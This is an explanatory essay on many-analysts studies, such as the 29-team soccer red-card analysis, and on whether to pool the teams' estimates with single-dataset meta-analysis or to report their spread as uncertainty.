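# Many analyses of one dataset: pool them into one estimate, or report their spread as uncertainty?

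## What happens when many teams analyze the same data

In a many-analysts study, independent teams analyze the same dataset to answer the same question. Usually one team chooses a method and publishes one estimate, and readers never learn what a second team would have found in the same data. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, in *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies*, trace the approach to 1857, when four scholars separately translated an unseen Assyrian inscription to test whether the language had been deciphered correctly. Their translations agreed almost entirely, whereas statistical analyses often agree much less.

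In the best-known example, *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams with a total of 61 analysts examined whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards, which send a player off without a replacement, to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered 2,053 men who played in the top divisions of England, Germany, France and Spain in 2012–2013, and the 3,147 referees they had met over their careers. Each of the 146,028 rows paired one player with one referee and gave the number of matches they had shared and the number of red cards the referee had given the player. Two raters who did not know the research question had scored the players' skin tone from photographs, on a scale from 0 (very light) to 1 (very dark).

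The coordinators compared the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The odds ratio here is the odds of a red card for the darkest-toned players divided by the odds for the lightest-toned, so a value of 1 means no difference. If the lightest-toned players got a red card in 4 of every 1,000 games, an odds ratio of 1.31 would mean that the darkest-toned players got one in about 5.2 of every 1,000. The 29 estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams (69%) found a statistically significant positive effect, and the other nine found no significant effect in either direction.

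Whether a result is significant depends on its standard error, which measures sampling error, or how far the estimate would typically move if the analyst repeated the same analysis on new data from the same process. Team 23 reported an odds ratio of 1.31, whose logarithm is 0.27, and its results imply a standard error of about 0.09 on the log scale. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives the team's 95% confidence interval, 1.10 to 1.56. If the model is right, 95% of intervals built this way over many new datasets would contain the true value. Team 23's interval excludes 1, so the team is among the twenty with a significant result.

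Differences in expertise, peer ratings and prior beliefs did not clearly explain why the teams disagreed. Silberzahn and colleagues split the teams by statistical expertise and found about the same scatter in both groups. Teams whose plans got higher confidence ratings from their peers had a median odds ratio of 1.31, compared with 1.28 for the rest. Team leaders' beliefs before they saw the data correlated only weakly with their results (0.14), but with 29 teams the interval around that correlation ran from −0.25 to 0.49, so a moderate link is possible.

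### From rows to an estimate

An analyst who starts with the soccer study's 146,028 rows has to make a series of choices before producing an estimate. A fork is a choice with two or more defensible options, and a specification is one complete path through the forks that yields one estimate. In July 2014, Gordon-McKeon recorded one such path step by step in *Crowdstorming Project*.

Dropping players without a skin-tone rating removed about 21,400 pairs, dropping those without a listed position removed 8,461 more, and dropping pairs without data on the referee's country removed another 146, leaving 116,014. An analyst could as reasonably have kept the players without a position in a category of their own. The next choice was the model. Red cards are counts, nearly all of them zero, and their mean (0.0126 per pair) and variance (0.0127) are almost equal, as expected under a Poisson distribution,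 the standard model for counts of rare events. Gordon-McKeon therefore fitted a Poisson regression with the number of games as the exposure, so that the model described red cards per game. Fifteen of the 29 teams instead used logistic models, which treat a red card as a yes-or-no outcome.

The covariates, the other variables that the model holds constant, were the player's goals, yellow cards and position, plus two measures of skin-tone prejudice in the referee's home country. Gordon-McKeon also let the effect of skin tone vary with each of them. This gave a coefficient of 2.11 with a standard error of 1.53, which converts to a ratio of 8.24 with an interval from roughly 0.4 to 160. Gordon-McKeon concluded that it was hard to have much confidence in this estimate.

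The ratio of 8.24 is misleading on its own because the effect varies with the covariates. It applies only when all of them are zero, which means a defender with no goals and no yellow cards, in front of a referee whose country scores zero on both prejudice measures. With the scores for the first referee in the file, who came from Greece, the same fitted model gives a ratio of about 1.6. None of the 29 published results is 8.24, so it was evidently not any team's final figure.

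Teams also had to choose how to compute the standard error. The same player or referee appears in many rows, so the rows are not independent. Some teams ignored this. Others used clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation among rows that share a player or referee, or added a variance component, a term that gives each player or referee its own baseline rate. The table shows six of the published results from Silberzahn and colleagues. The covariate counts leave out the number of games, which every team used.

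| Team | Model | Treatment of repeated players and referees | Covariates | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Spearman correlation | None | 3 | 1.21 (1.20–1.21) |
| 14 | Weighted least squares | Clustered standard errors | 6 | 1.21 (0.97–1.46) |
| 17 | Bayesian logistic | Variance component | 2 | 0.96 (0.77–1.18) |
| 23 | Mixed-model logistic | Variance component | 2 | 1.31 (1.10–1.56) |
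| 28 | Mixed-effects logistic | Variance component | 2 | 1.38 (1.12–1.71) |
| 27 | Poisson | None | 1 | 2.93 (0.11–78.66) |

Teams 4 and 14 have the same estimate, but their intervals differ so much in width that only one result counts as significant. Teams 17 and 28 appear from their descriptions to have used nearly identical methods, with the same number of covariates, yet one estimate is above 1 and the other is below it.

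Some of the sharpest disagreement was over whether it was defensible to control for two covariates, the player's club and his league. Clubs and leagues may differ in how roughly they play, which is a reason to hold them constant. But the file listed only each player's club and league at the time the coordinators obtained the data, while the red cards came from his whole career. Gordon-McKeon left both variables out for a similar reason, but ten teams had included them. Then the leader of Team 10 found, in a preliminary reanalysis, that the two variables might be the reason some teams' results were nonsignificant. The coordinators asked the ten teams to rerun their models without them and let each team choose which version to keep. One coauthor, D. Molden, strongly objected. He argued that some 150 to 200 players per league change clubs or leagues every year, so using these variables was a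 major mistake and not a defensible choice. Several teams kept them anyway. The final models of seven teams list league country, and those of four list club.

The teams may have been estimating different quantities, which is a more basic difference than their choice of methods. An estimand is the exact quantity an analyst sets out to estimate, stated separately from the method. "Are referees more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players?" could refer to the raw difference in red-card rates, or to the difference among players who play the same position and are otherwise alike. These are different quantities, and more data would not make them equal. Critics of the study have said that its question didn't specify the estimand.

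### Many analysts and the multiverse

One team could in principle explore all of this alone through a multiverse analysis, in which it lists and runs every defensible specification for a question and dataset. The set of these specifications, called the multiverse, grows quickly with the number of choices. In an example from Aczel and colleagues, four two-way choices give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 paths. The 29 teams analyzing the soccer data used 14 covariates between them, apart from the number of games. Including or excluding each one gives 16,384 possible sets, before any choice of model, and the teams used 21 of them.

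A many-analysts study produces an analysis ensemble, which is the set of independent analyses, by people or AI agents, actually collected for one question. The ensemble includes only analyses that somebody judged best. A multiverse usually gives equal weight to every listed specification, including some that no analyst would have picked first, and it can contain only what its one team thought of. In an ensemble, popular choices appear many times and unpopular ones may never appear. Of the 29 teams that analyzed the soccer data, 20 controlled for the player's position, whereas a multiverse that switched each covariate on and off would do so in exactly half of its specifications. Silberzahn and colleagues recommend the multiverse to analysts working alone and say that a crowd brings skills and perspectives that no single team has.

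The ensemble's value depends on the analysts working separately, and Aczel and colleagues advise that they not discuss their analyses until all the initial reports are in. The soccer teams followed this practice in their first round. Each team then saw the others' methods, but not their results, received comments from about five other teams on average, and could revise its analysis. The 29 published estimates were made after this exchange, so they are not strictly independent. The organizers expected the feedback, if anything, to bring the teams' results closer together, which makes the remaining spread more striking.

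Aczel and colleagues describe two articles in the journal *Surgery* that used the same dataset and reached opposite conclusions about whether a retrieval bag reduces infections after keyhole removal of the appendix. Two analyses are enough to show that conclusions can differ, but measuring how much they vary takes more analysts, and finding out how common the problem is takes more datasets. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* had 29 teams but only one set of messy observational data, and its organizers said they had not tested how far the result generalizes. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, 2026) was much broader, with at least five reanalysts working independently on one claim from each of 100 published studies.

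### Sampling variance and analytic variance

Two things can move an estimate: a different draw of data and a different analyst. The law of total variance separates them. Suppose someone draws a new dataset from the same process and hands it to an analyst picked at random. Write $\hat\theta$ for the resulting estimate and $A$ for the analysis. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) \;=\; \operatorname{E}_A\big[\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta \mid A)\big] \;+\; \operatorname{Var}_A\big(\operatorname{E}[\hat\theta \mid A]\big)$$

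Total variance is the average sampling variance plus the variance across analyses. The sampling variance of one analysis is the variance of its estimates across repeated datasets (its squared standard error), and the first term averages this over analyses. The second term is the variance, across analyses, of the average estimate each would give over endless fresh datasets, which removes sampling error. The square root of this second term is the between-analyst heterogeneity, written $\tau$ (tau). More data shrinks the first term toward zero but need not shrink $\tau$.

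It is tempting to read $\tau$ straight off the 29 estimates, but their spread mixes the two parts. All the teams had the same draw of data, so their sampling errors partly move together. If dark-toned players happened to be unlucky in these particular matches, nearly every team's estimate rises. With $\bar\sigma^2$ for the average sampling variance and $\bar c$ for the average covariance between two teams' sampling errors, the variance to expect among estimates from one dataset is

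$$\tau^2 + \bar\sigma^2 - \bar c$$

If all teams had the same error, $\bar c$ would equal $\bar\sigma^2$ and the observed spread would reflect only $\tau$. If the errors were unrelated, as they roughly are when studies collect separate data, the spread would also include all of $\bar\sigma^2$.

The published intervals allow a rough calculation on the log scale. Without the two largest estimates (2.88 and 2.93), the variance among the other 27 is about 0.020, and their average sampling variance is about 0.014. Depending on how strongly the teams' errors are correlated, $\tau$ is between 0.08 and 0.14. The typical team's standard error is about 0.10, so for most of these teams the choice of analyst mattered about as much as sampling error. The calculation is very sensitive to the two omitted estimates. Including them triples the variance among the estimates, and Team 27's very wide interval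 alone then accounts for nearly four-fifths of the average sampling variance.

### What to do with 29 numbers

The formula separates out the analytic part of the variance, but researchers differ on what to do with it. Some would average the 29 estimates. If these are imperfect measurements of a single quantity, meta-analysis can combine them into a pooled estimate with an interval. Others would report the spread itself, because a reader who sees only one team's interval can't know that equally careful teams got different results. Still others would first check each analysis to find out which are wrong and which answer a different question, since an average or a range means little if it mixes mistakes with answers to several questions.

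The choice matters when training a language model to state its uncertainty about a dataset. A model that runs one specification and reports the standard error accounts only for sampling variance. On the soccer data, it might report a range of 1.10 to 1.56, as Team 23 did. To teach it to account for other analyses too, the trainer needs a target to score it against, and that target depends on how the trainer interprets the 29 estimates. Scoring against a pooled estimate would reward the model for coming close to one central value, while scoring against the spread would reward it for giving a range that contains most analysts' estimates, such as 1.02 to 1.71, which covers the middle 25 of the 29. But if much of that spread is error, a model trained to match it learns to predict other people's mistakes. If the teams were answering different questions, the model should ask which one the user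 means before giving any range.

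## The case for pooling the analyses into one estimate

A football association that wants to know whether its referees are biased against dark-skinned players needs an overall estimate, not 29 separate odds ratios, and some idea of how much to trust it. Most many-analysts studies provide neither. In *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis for Many-Analysts and Multiverse Studies*, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025) observe that most of these studies show a forest plot, a chart with one line for each team's estimate and interval, and that researchers often draw their conclusions from descriptive statistics alone. But a forest plot doesn't test a hypothesis. Counting significant results doesn't help much either, because the twenty teams of analysts that found a significant effect all used data from the same matches, so their results are not twenty separate confirmations.

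Another argument for pooling is that a single analysis can show only whether a hypothesis holds under the population, design and method the researchers happened to choose, while readers usually want to know whether it holds on average across all equally justifiable choices. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, see no reason for researchers to care more about the first question than the second, at least for designs and analyses. They want many-analysts studies to go beyond showing that results vary and to develop pooled hypothesis tests.

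Averaging may also cancel out choices that only some groups make. Kowall, Ahrenfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, asked 16 groups of analysts whether people who have never married get more cardiovascular disease than people who live with a spouse. All the groups used the same survey of older Europeans, but they excluded different people, such as anyone who had married before 18, anyone from Israel, anyone under 55 at recruitment or anyone born after 1954. If such rules push some estimates up and others down, most of their effect disappears from the average. Averaging does not cancel the effect of choices that every group shares. All 16 groups dropped people with missing answers and none used multiple imputation, which fills the gaps with several plausible values, so any bias from missing data would remain in the average however many groups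 took part.

### Agreement behind different verdicts

The best evidence that pooling can uncover agreement comes from brain imaging. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same functional MRI scans, which track brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The scans were of 108 people accepting or rejecting gambles with an equal chance of winning one sum of money or losing another. All but one of the teams had published imaging research before. They had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses by their usual methods and answer yes or no to each. Each hypothesis linked activity in a particular brain region to a feature of the task, such as the size of the possible gain.

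No two teams used the same workflow, and their conclusions differed. On hypothesis 5, 84% of teams said yes, while on three others only about 6% did. On the remaining five, between 21% and 37% said yes. Averaged over all nine hypotheses, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of half.

Each team also submitted a statistical map, which gives a test statistic for every voxel, or small cube of brain tissue. For each hypothesis, a large cluster of teams had similar maps before applying any cutoff for significance, with an average correlation between 0.44 and 0.85. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues then combined the maps in a meta-analysis that allowed for the correlation due to shared data. They found significant activity somewhere in the brain for every hypothesis except the ninth, and the pooled maps supported hypotheses 2, 4, 5 and 6. A majority vote of the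 teams would have given the opposite answer on three of those four.

A yes-or-no verdict discards information, since a team that just misses its cutoff reports the same "no" as a team that finds nothing. But differing cutoffs explain only part of the disagreement. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied one cutoff and one definition of each region to all the maps, the yes-or-no results still varied about as much. At many voxels, the maps differed by several times as much as one would expect from separate datasets. The consensus therefore means that the average map shows an effect, not that the teams' maps agree on its size.

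### How ordinary meta-analysis overstates the evidence

Most methods for combining results assume that each result comes from separate data. Stouffer's method, for example, combines z-scores, which have a mean of zero and a variance of one when there is no effect. The analyst averages $K$ of them and multiplies by $\sqrt{K}$, because the average of $K$ independent z-scores has variance $1/K$. If every pair of z-scores has correlation $r$, the result has variance $1+(K-1)r$ instead of 1.

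With 20 analyses and a correlation of 0.8, that variance is 16.2. A test meant to have a 5% false positive rate would then have a rate of about 63%. In *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, Lefort-Besnard, Nichols and Maumet (2025) simulated maps with no true effect at several levels of correlation and found the same kind of severe inflation. They divided the average z-score by its actual standard deviation, calculated from the correlations between analyses, which brought false positives back to about 5% in their simulations.

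The corrected test can still give stronger evidence than a typical team had. For 55 maps with a correlation of 0.5, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.71, so an average z-score of 1.5 becomes a pooled score of 2.1, which is significant at the usual level. Averaging strengthens the evidence without new data because it removes some of the noise that the teams' separate pipelines added. Lefort-Besnard and colleagues found this amplification puzzling, so they designed versions of the test that limit it, but those versions gave similar results on two real datasets.

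For estimates such as odds ratios, the usual tool is a random-effects meta-analysis. Write $y_k$ for the estimate from analysis $k$ and $\text{se}_k$ for its standard error. The model is

$$\theta_k \sim \text{Normal}(\mu, \tau^2), \qquad y_k \sim \text{Normal}(\theta_k, \text{se}_k^2)$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the effect that analysis $k$ would find without sampling error, $\mu$ is the average of these effects, and $\tau$ is the between-analyst heterogeneity. Setting $\tau$ to zero gives the common-effect model, in which every analysis targets the same value. The standard error of the pooled estimate is

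$$\text{se}(\hat\mu) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\sum_k 1/(\text{se}_k^2+\tau^2)}}$$

If all the standard errors are equal, this simplifies to $\sqrt{(\text{se}^2+\tau^2)/K}$, which falls toward zero as $K$ grows. That makes sense for $K$ separate studies, since each brings new data. But if the $K$ analyses use one dataset, the formula would give a thousand copies of the same regression a pooled standard error near zero, even though the copies add no information.

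To see what the formula should be, suppose that all the analysts share one sampling error $e$, so that $y_k = \mu + a_k + e$, where $a_k$ is the deviation due to analyst $k$'s choices. The average of the estimates is $\mu + \bar a + e$. The analysts' deviations average out but the shared error does not, which gives

$$\text{se}(\hat\mu) = \sqrt{\text{se}^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{K}}$$

If the standard error is 0.15 and $\tau$ is 0.10, both formulas give 0.180 with one analyst. With 29 analysts, the ordinary formula gives $\sqrt{0.0325/29} \approx 0.033$ and the corrected one gives $\sqrt{0.0225 + 0.01/29} \approx 0.151$, so the ordinary interval is less than a quarter as wide as it should be. More analysts would not help much, because the corrected figure is already 0.153 with ten analysts and can't fall below 0.150.

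### Single-dataset meta-analysis

Bartoš and colleagues turn this reasoning into a method that works with unequal standard errors. A likelihood describes how well each possible value of the effect fits a reported result, and a standard meta-analysis multiplies the likelihoods of all the results. If 29 teams run the same analysis, the product is one likelihood raised to the 29th power, which uses the same data 29 times. Bartoš and colleagues instead raise each likelihood to a power $w_k$ and require these weights to sum to one. Taking logarithms turns the powers into multipliers and the products into sums, so the log-likelihood is

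$$\ell = \sum_k \Big[\, w_k \log f(y_k;\, \theta_k, \text{se}_k) + \log g(\theta_k;\, \mu, \tau) \Big]$$

Here $f$ is the normal density of an estimate around its own effect, and $g$ is the normal density of the effects around their average. Only $f$ is weighted. With equal weights of $1/29$, the weighted product of 29 identical likelihoods equals just one of those likelihoods.

Raising a normal likelihood to the power $w_k$ has the same effect as dividing its variance by $w_k$, so standard software can do the calculation in two stages. The analyst first estimates $\tau$ with an ordinary random-effects meta-analysis, then fixes $\tau$ at that value, multiplies every squared standard error by $K$, and reruns the meta-analysis to get the pooled estimate. In the worked example, each squared standard error rises from 0.0225 to 0.6525. Adding $\tau^2$ gives 0.6625, and dividing by 29 and taking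 the square root gives 0.151, as before.

Bartoš and colleagues use separate stages because each team's analysis repeats the same information about $\mu$ but adds new information about $\tau$. They also assume that the teams share an estimand and that their analyses are representative of the plausible ones. The method needs only each team's estimate and standard error, so the organizers don't have to rerun anyone's code.

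Their three reanalyses show how much the correction matters. The first covers the 29 soccer estimates, the second uses Kowall and colleagues' data on marital status, and the third uses 1,667 specifications from Orben and Przybylski's (2019) multiverse analysis of digital technology use and well-being among British adolescents. Bartoš and colleagues report no ordinary interval for marital status. But the estimated $\tau$ was zero, so dividing the corrected standard error by the square root of the number of estimates gives a close approximation, which the table includes.

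| Data | Ordinary pooled estimate (95% interval) | Corrected pooled estimate (95% interval) | Estimated τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer, odds ratio | 1.27 (1.20 to 1.35) | 1.24 (1.11 to 1.39) | 0.13 |
| Marital status, relative risk | 1.12 (about 1.08 to 1.16) | 1.12 (0.98 to 1.28) | 0.00 |
| Technology use, standardized coefficient | −0.010 (−0.011 to −0.009) | −0.01 (−0.03 to 0.01) | 0.017 |

After the correction, the soccer result still excludes zero effect, but the other two no longer do. The change is even larger in Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. With the ordinary method, the marital status data were 120,456 times more probable if there was an association than if there was none. After the correction, they were 7.29 times more probable if there was none. For technology use, the Bayes factor went from $2.3 \times 10^{78}$ in favor of an association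 to 49.7 against it.

The corrected Bayes factors also depend on which effects the analysts considered plausible beforehand. For marital status, Bartoš and colleagues used a prior distribution with a standard deviation of 2 on the log scale, so one standard deviation corresponds to a sevenfold difference in risk. With a prior this wide, a relative risk of 1.12 is hard to distinguish from no effect. The corrected interval is easier to interpret and is compatible with anything from no association to a moderate one.

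All of these intervals are for the average over analyses, so they don't show where a new team's estimate is likely to fall.

### Overconfident teams

The corrected soccer interval is still suspiciously narrow. It implies a standard error of about 0.057 on the log scale, while Team 23's was 0.09 and the typical team's was 0.10. If the method uses the data only once, pooling should not give a much smaller standard error than a sound single analysis.

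This happens because equal likelihood weights do not give the teams equal influence. In the second stage, each team's influence is proportional to $1/(K\,\text{se}_k^2 + \tau^2)$, so a team that reports a tiny standard error counts for far more than the others. Team 4 shows this most clearly, because it ignored the repeated players and referees and so reported an extremely narrow interval. In an ordinary random-effects analysis with $\tau$ at 0.13, Team 4 has about 1.6 times the influence of a typical team. In the second stage of the corrected analysis, it has about 18 times the influence of a typical team, because multiplying the squared standard errors by 29 reduces the influence of every team except those whose standard errors are close to zero.

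A rough check is to give every team the typical standard error of 0.10 and keep $\tau$ at 0.13. The pooled standard error is then 0.103, and the interval around the median odds ratio of 1.31 runs from about 1.07 to 1.60. This is still evidence of a difference between light- and dark-skinned players, but the p-value is near 0.01 instead of the 0.0002 that Bartoš and colleagues report. The method corrects for using the data repeatedly, but it still relies on each team to report its precision correctly.

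### The estimate of heterogeneity

The first stage has a different problem, which is that the standard estimate of between-analyst heterogeneity, $\tau$, should be too low under Bartoš and colleagues' own assumption of complete overlap. They nonetheless write that standard meta-analysis "may still yield a valid estimate of between-analyst heterogeneity" when all the estimates come from one dataset.

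Return to the model $y_k = \mu + a_k + e$. Subtracting the average from each estimate leaves $a_k - \bar a$, because the shared error $e$ moves every estimate by the same amount and cancels. The expected variance of the estimates is therefore $\tau^2$, with no sampling error in it. An ordinary random-effects analysis assumes that the variance also contains $\text{se}^2$ and removes it. With equal standard errors and an observed variance of $S^2$, it estimates

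$$\hat\tau^2 = \max(0,\; S^2 - \text{se}^2)$$

Since $S^2$ is already about $\tau^2$, the analyst's estimate of $\tau^2$ is roughly $\tau^2 - \text{se}^2$, or zero if that is negative. In the worked example the difference is $0.01 - 0.0225$, which is negative, so the first stage would almost always estimate $\tau$ as zero when it is really 0.10.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree when the teams share only part of their sampling error. Subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of the estimates leaves $\tau^2 - \bar c$, where $\bar c$ is the average covariance between two teams' sampling errors. This underestimates $\tau^2$ whenever the errors are positively correlated. Holzmeister and colleagues likewise describe random-effects estimates from many-analysts studies as lower bounds. For the soccer data, they get a $\tau$ of 0.107 after dropping two teams with unusually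 small standard errors.

The simulation by Bartoš and colleagues does not settle the matter in their favor. In each repetition they generated 100 observations, fitted one regression and created the other analysts' results from it. For the runs with heterogeneity, they added random deviations with a standard deviation of 0.10 to that one estimate, so all the simulated analysts shared its sampling error. The regression's standard error is also about 0.10, so by the formula above, the first stage should estimate a $\tau$ close to zero. They did not report how accurate this estimate was, reasoning that the ordinary and corrected methods both use it. They found that the corrected standard errors were slightly too small when there was heterogeneity. They attribute this to $\tau$ being hard to estimate from few analyses, but an estimate that is systematically too low would also contribute.

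The pooled interval hardly changes. In the worked example, replacing the true $\tau$ with zero lowers the pooled standard error only from 0.151 to 0.150, because the heterogeneity term is divided by 29. But the value of $\tau$ itself is then wrong, which matters to anyone who wants to know how much analysts disagree.

Marital status is a real example. The pooled estimates ranged from 1.10 to 1.16, and the standard estimate of $\tau$ was 0.00 with an interval from 0.00 to 0.00. Each estimate had a standard error of around 0.07 on the log scale. Fourteen estimates with independent errors that large would typically spread over a range of more than 0.2, but these cover only about 0.05, which is a clear sign that they share sampling error. If the error is entirely shared, the range implies a $\tau$ between about 0.01 and 0.03, which is small but not zero.

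Even that figure reflects only a small part of what the analysts did differently. The 16 groups' own main results were hazard ratios, odds ratios and relative risks between 0.72 and 1.31. Because these are different measures, Bartoš and colleagues did not pool them. They used a supplementary analysis in which one team ran the groups' chosen sets of control variables through the same model on the same 15,449 people, so only the control variables varied. When Kowall and colleagues kept the controls fixed and compared people at a single point in time instead of following them over the years, the relative risk went from 1.10 to 0.76. The $\tau$ of 0.00 therefore shows that the choice of control variables made little difference, but it does not measure how far the 16 groups disagreed.

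One solution is to report a range for $\tau$, with one end assuming that the teams' errors are unrelated and the other that they are entirely shared, like the range of 0.08 to 0.14 for 27 of the soccer teams. A more precise answer requires knowing the correlation between the teams' errors. Holzmeister and colleagues suggest a bootstrap, in which the organizers repeatedly resample the data and the analyses to see how the estimates vary together. The bootstrap requires working code from every team, so it gives up the main practical advantage of single-dataset meta-analysis.

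### Choosing the weights

If every team gets equal weight, popular methods count for more in the pooled estimate than rare ones. When a team submits several estimates, its weight can be split among them so that its total weight stays the same.

Organizers could also give more weight to better analyses. They would have to judge quality before seeing the results, or they could choose weights to get the answer they wanted. Weighting by peer ratings would probably have made little difference to the soccer result, since the highly rated teams had almost the same median as the rest.

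Generalized least squares is an alternative that gives less weight to analyses that closely resemble each other, which is sensible if half of the results are near-copies of one pipeline. But it failed when Lefort-Besnard and colleagues tried it on 55 of the maps from the imaging study. For the first hypothesis, 9% to 14% of voxels showed significant activity under the equal-weight methods, compared with 48% and 60% under the two versions of generalized least squares. Most of the extra activity came from a small group of maps that ran opposite to the majority, which the method gave more influence because they were unusual. In the original study, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues had traced four of the seven opposite maps to models that did not properly separate the response to gains from general brain activity during the task. On 24 much more similar pipelines from a single laboratory, all the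 corrected methods gave very similar results. Lefort-Besnard and colleagues recommend equal weights as the default.

Weights can also depend on how well each model fits. Bayesian model averaging weights models by their probability given the data, and stacking chooses the weights that best predict observations left out of the fitting. Both methods require all the models to analyze the same outcome on the same observations, and the soccer teams' models did not all do so. A model that predicts well can also give a poor estimate of the effect. Yellow cards help to predict red cards, for example, but if referees are also biased when they give yellow cards, controlling for them hides part of the bias the study was meant to measure.

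## The case for reporting the spread as uncertainty

Pooling the 29 soccer results produces one estimate with one interval, whatever the weights. Some researchers think this discards evidence of how much the answer depends on who does the analysis, which they consider the most useful product of a many-analysts study. They would report the spread of the estimates as a separate kind of uncertainty, alongside sampling error.

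The argument for reporting the spread starts from the fact that the theories behind a study rarely place strong restrictions on its analysis, as Aczel and colleagues write. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, likewise find that researchers can often defend their choices on methodological grounds but can rarely give a strong theoretical reason for them. If two analyses are equally defensible, nobody has grounds to call one the result and the other a robustness check. A confidence interval from either one understates the uncertainty because it covers only sampling error.

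The soccer data illustrate how large the understatement can be. Combining Team 23's standard error of 0.09 with the heterogeneity of 0.13 that Bartoš and colleagues estimated gives $\sqrt{0.09^2 + 0.13^2} \approx 0.16$, which widens the team's interval from 1.10–1.56 to about 0.96–1.79. The wider interval, which no longer excludes an odds ratio of 1, is the appropriate one for a reader who has seen only Team 23's report and wants to know the average result across analysts.

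### Nine estimates of the reproduction number

In *One statistical analysis must not rule them all*, Wagenmakers, Sarafoglou and Aczel (2022) write that any single analysis "hides an iceberg of uncertainty". Their example is the reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. In 2020 a British government advisory group, the Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Modelling, asked nine teams to estimate R for COVID-19.

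On 8 October 2020 the most optimistic team put R at 1.15, with a lower bound of 0.96. The most pessimistic team put it at 1.66, with an upper bound of 1.82. If both intervals were roughly symmetric, the optimistic one ended near 1.34 and the pessimistic one began near 1.50, so they did not overlap and at least one of them did not contain the true value. Starting from 100 cases, an R of 1.15 leads to about 200 new cases in the fifth round of infection, while an R of 1.66 leads to about 1,260.

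A pooled value of around 1.4 would have been a reasonable best guess, but a hospital planner also needs to know that competent teams disagreed this much. According to Wagenmakers and colleagues, the nine estimates differed by much more than any single team's own interval would suggest. Some of that spread came from differences in data rather than analytic choices, however, because the teams could choose among deaths, hospital admissions and testing rates. In a many-analysts study, all the teams use the same data.

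Reporting the spread may also protect public trust. According to *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability*, the public readily accepts imprecise results that agree with each other, but results that look precise and contradict each other damage the credibility of research. Nine separate papers with nine narrow intervals would have looked precise and contradicted each other. ELTE, Aczel's university in Budapest, notes that researchers in particle physics and climate modelling already test alternative models routinely.

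### One team and 120 datasets

A single team can make the same point with a multiverse analysis. Steegen et al. (2016) observe that researchers partly construct the data they analyze by excluding people, combining answers and cutting scales into categories, so if those steps are arbitrary, the result is too.

They demonstrated this on a 2013 study by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius, which asked whether women's religiosity changes with fertility over the menstrual cycle. The original analysis of 275 women found that single women were less religious when fertility was high, while women in relationships were more religious. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, was 0.012.

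Steegen et al. identified five choices in how the data had been prepared. One was how to classify women who described themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner". The original researchers counted them as single, but counting them as in a relationship or leaving them out would have been as reasonable. Another was the definition of high fertility. The 2013 study used days 7 to 14 of the cycle, while other papers by Durante and collaborators used days 6 to 14, 8 to 14 or 9 to 17. The other three choices were how to predict the next period, whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and whether to exclude women unsure of their dates. The options gave 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, of which 60 were inconsistent, leaving 120 datasets.

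The same test gave a significant result in 7 of the 120 datasets. The p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they would be across many independent studies of a nonexistent effect. That comparison is only suggestive, because the datasets come from the same women and some of the exclusion rules shrink the sample, which makes a real effect harder to detect. But a reader of the 2013 paper could not have known that the finding depended on these choices, and the alternatives for several of them came from the researchers' own work.

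### Nonstandard errors and specification curves

One way to summarize what a pooled estimate leaves out is the nonstandard error, the dispersion of estimates across analysts who work on the same data. The term comes from a finance study with 164 teams and is a play on the standard error, with the analysts varying instead of the data. Measured as a standard deviation, it reflects both $\tau$ and any sampling error that the analysts do not share. For 27 of the soccer teams it is about 0.14 on the log scale, but adding the two largest estimates raises it to about 0.24. A measure that is less sensitive to extremes, such as the range of the middle half of the estimates, is therefore often a better choice.

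Adding analysts makes a pooled estimate more precise, up to a point, but the nonstandard error settles at a fixed value because adding analysts does not make their estimates more alike. Even if a thousand teams disagreed strongly, their pooled interval might be no wider than one team's interval.

A specification curve shows where the disagreement comes from. The researcher runs every specification and plots the estimates from smallest to largest, with marks below each one showing the choices behind it. If all the low estimates share a choice that the high ones lack, that choice is probably responsible. In the marital status data, for example, the association reversed direction depending on whether an analysis followed people over time or compared them at a single moment, and a curve would separate the two kinds of analysis. Pooling one result of each kind would give a relative risk of about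 0.91, which neither analysis found, and would hide the reversal.

A specification curve can also support a firm conclusion. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, describes how Rohrer used one in 2017 to examine whether birth order affects narrow personality traits such as risk taking. For almost every trait, the vast majority of specifications showed no significant difference. The curve also showed which specifications a researcher could pick to get nearly any other result.

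The results of both tools depend on which analyses are included. After Orben and Przybylski concluded from a specification curve that any link between technology use and adolescent well-being was small, Twenge and colleagues built their own curve from the same three datasets and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. Rohrer and colleagues cite this as an example of how readers can reject the choice of specifications, however many there are. Gelman also co-wrote the 2016 multiverse paper, and he and his coauthors now regard the method mainly as a tool for reflection and criticism.

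Rohrer and colleagues also question what the spread means. If 113 of 120 specifications find nothing, it doesn't follow that there is probably nothing to find. They cite a 2022 survey of multiverse charts, by Hall and others, which calls this inference an "illusion of probability". Some specifications may be more likely to be right than others, and many are near-copies, so counting them exaggerates how certain the answer is. Hall and others recommend treating every result in the multiverse as possible, without attaching a probability to it. But then one bad specification can stretch the range by any amount. For the soccer teams, the upper end of the range would come from Team 27, whose estimate was by far the least precise.

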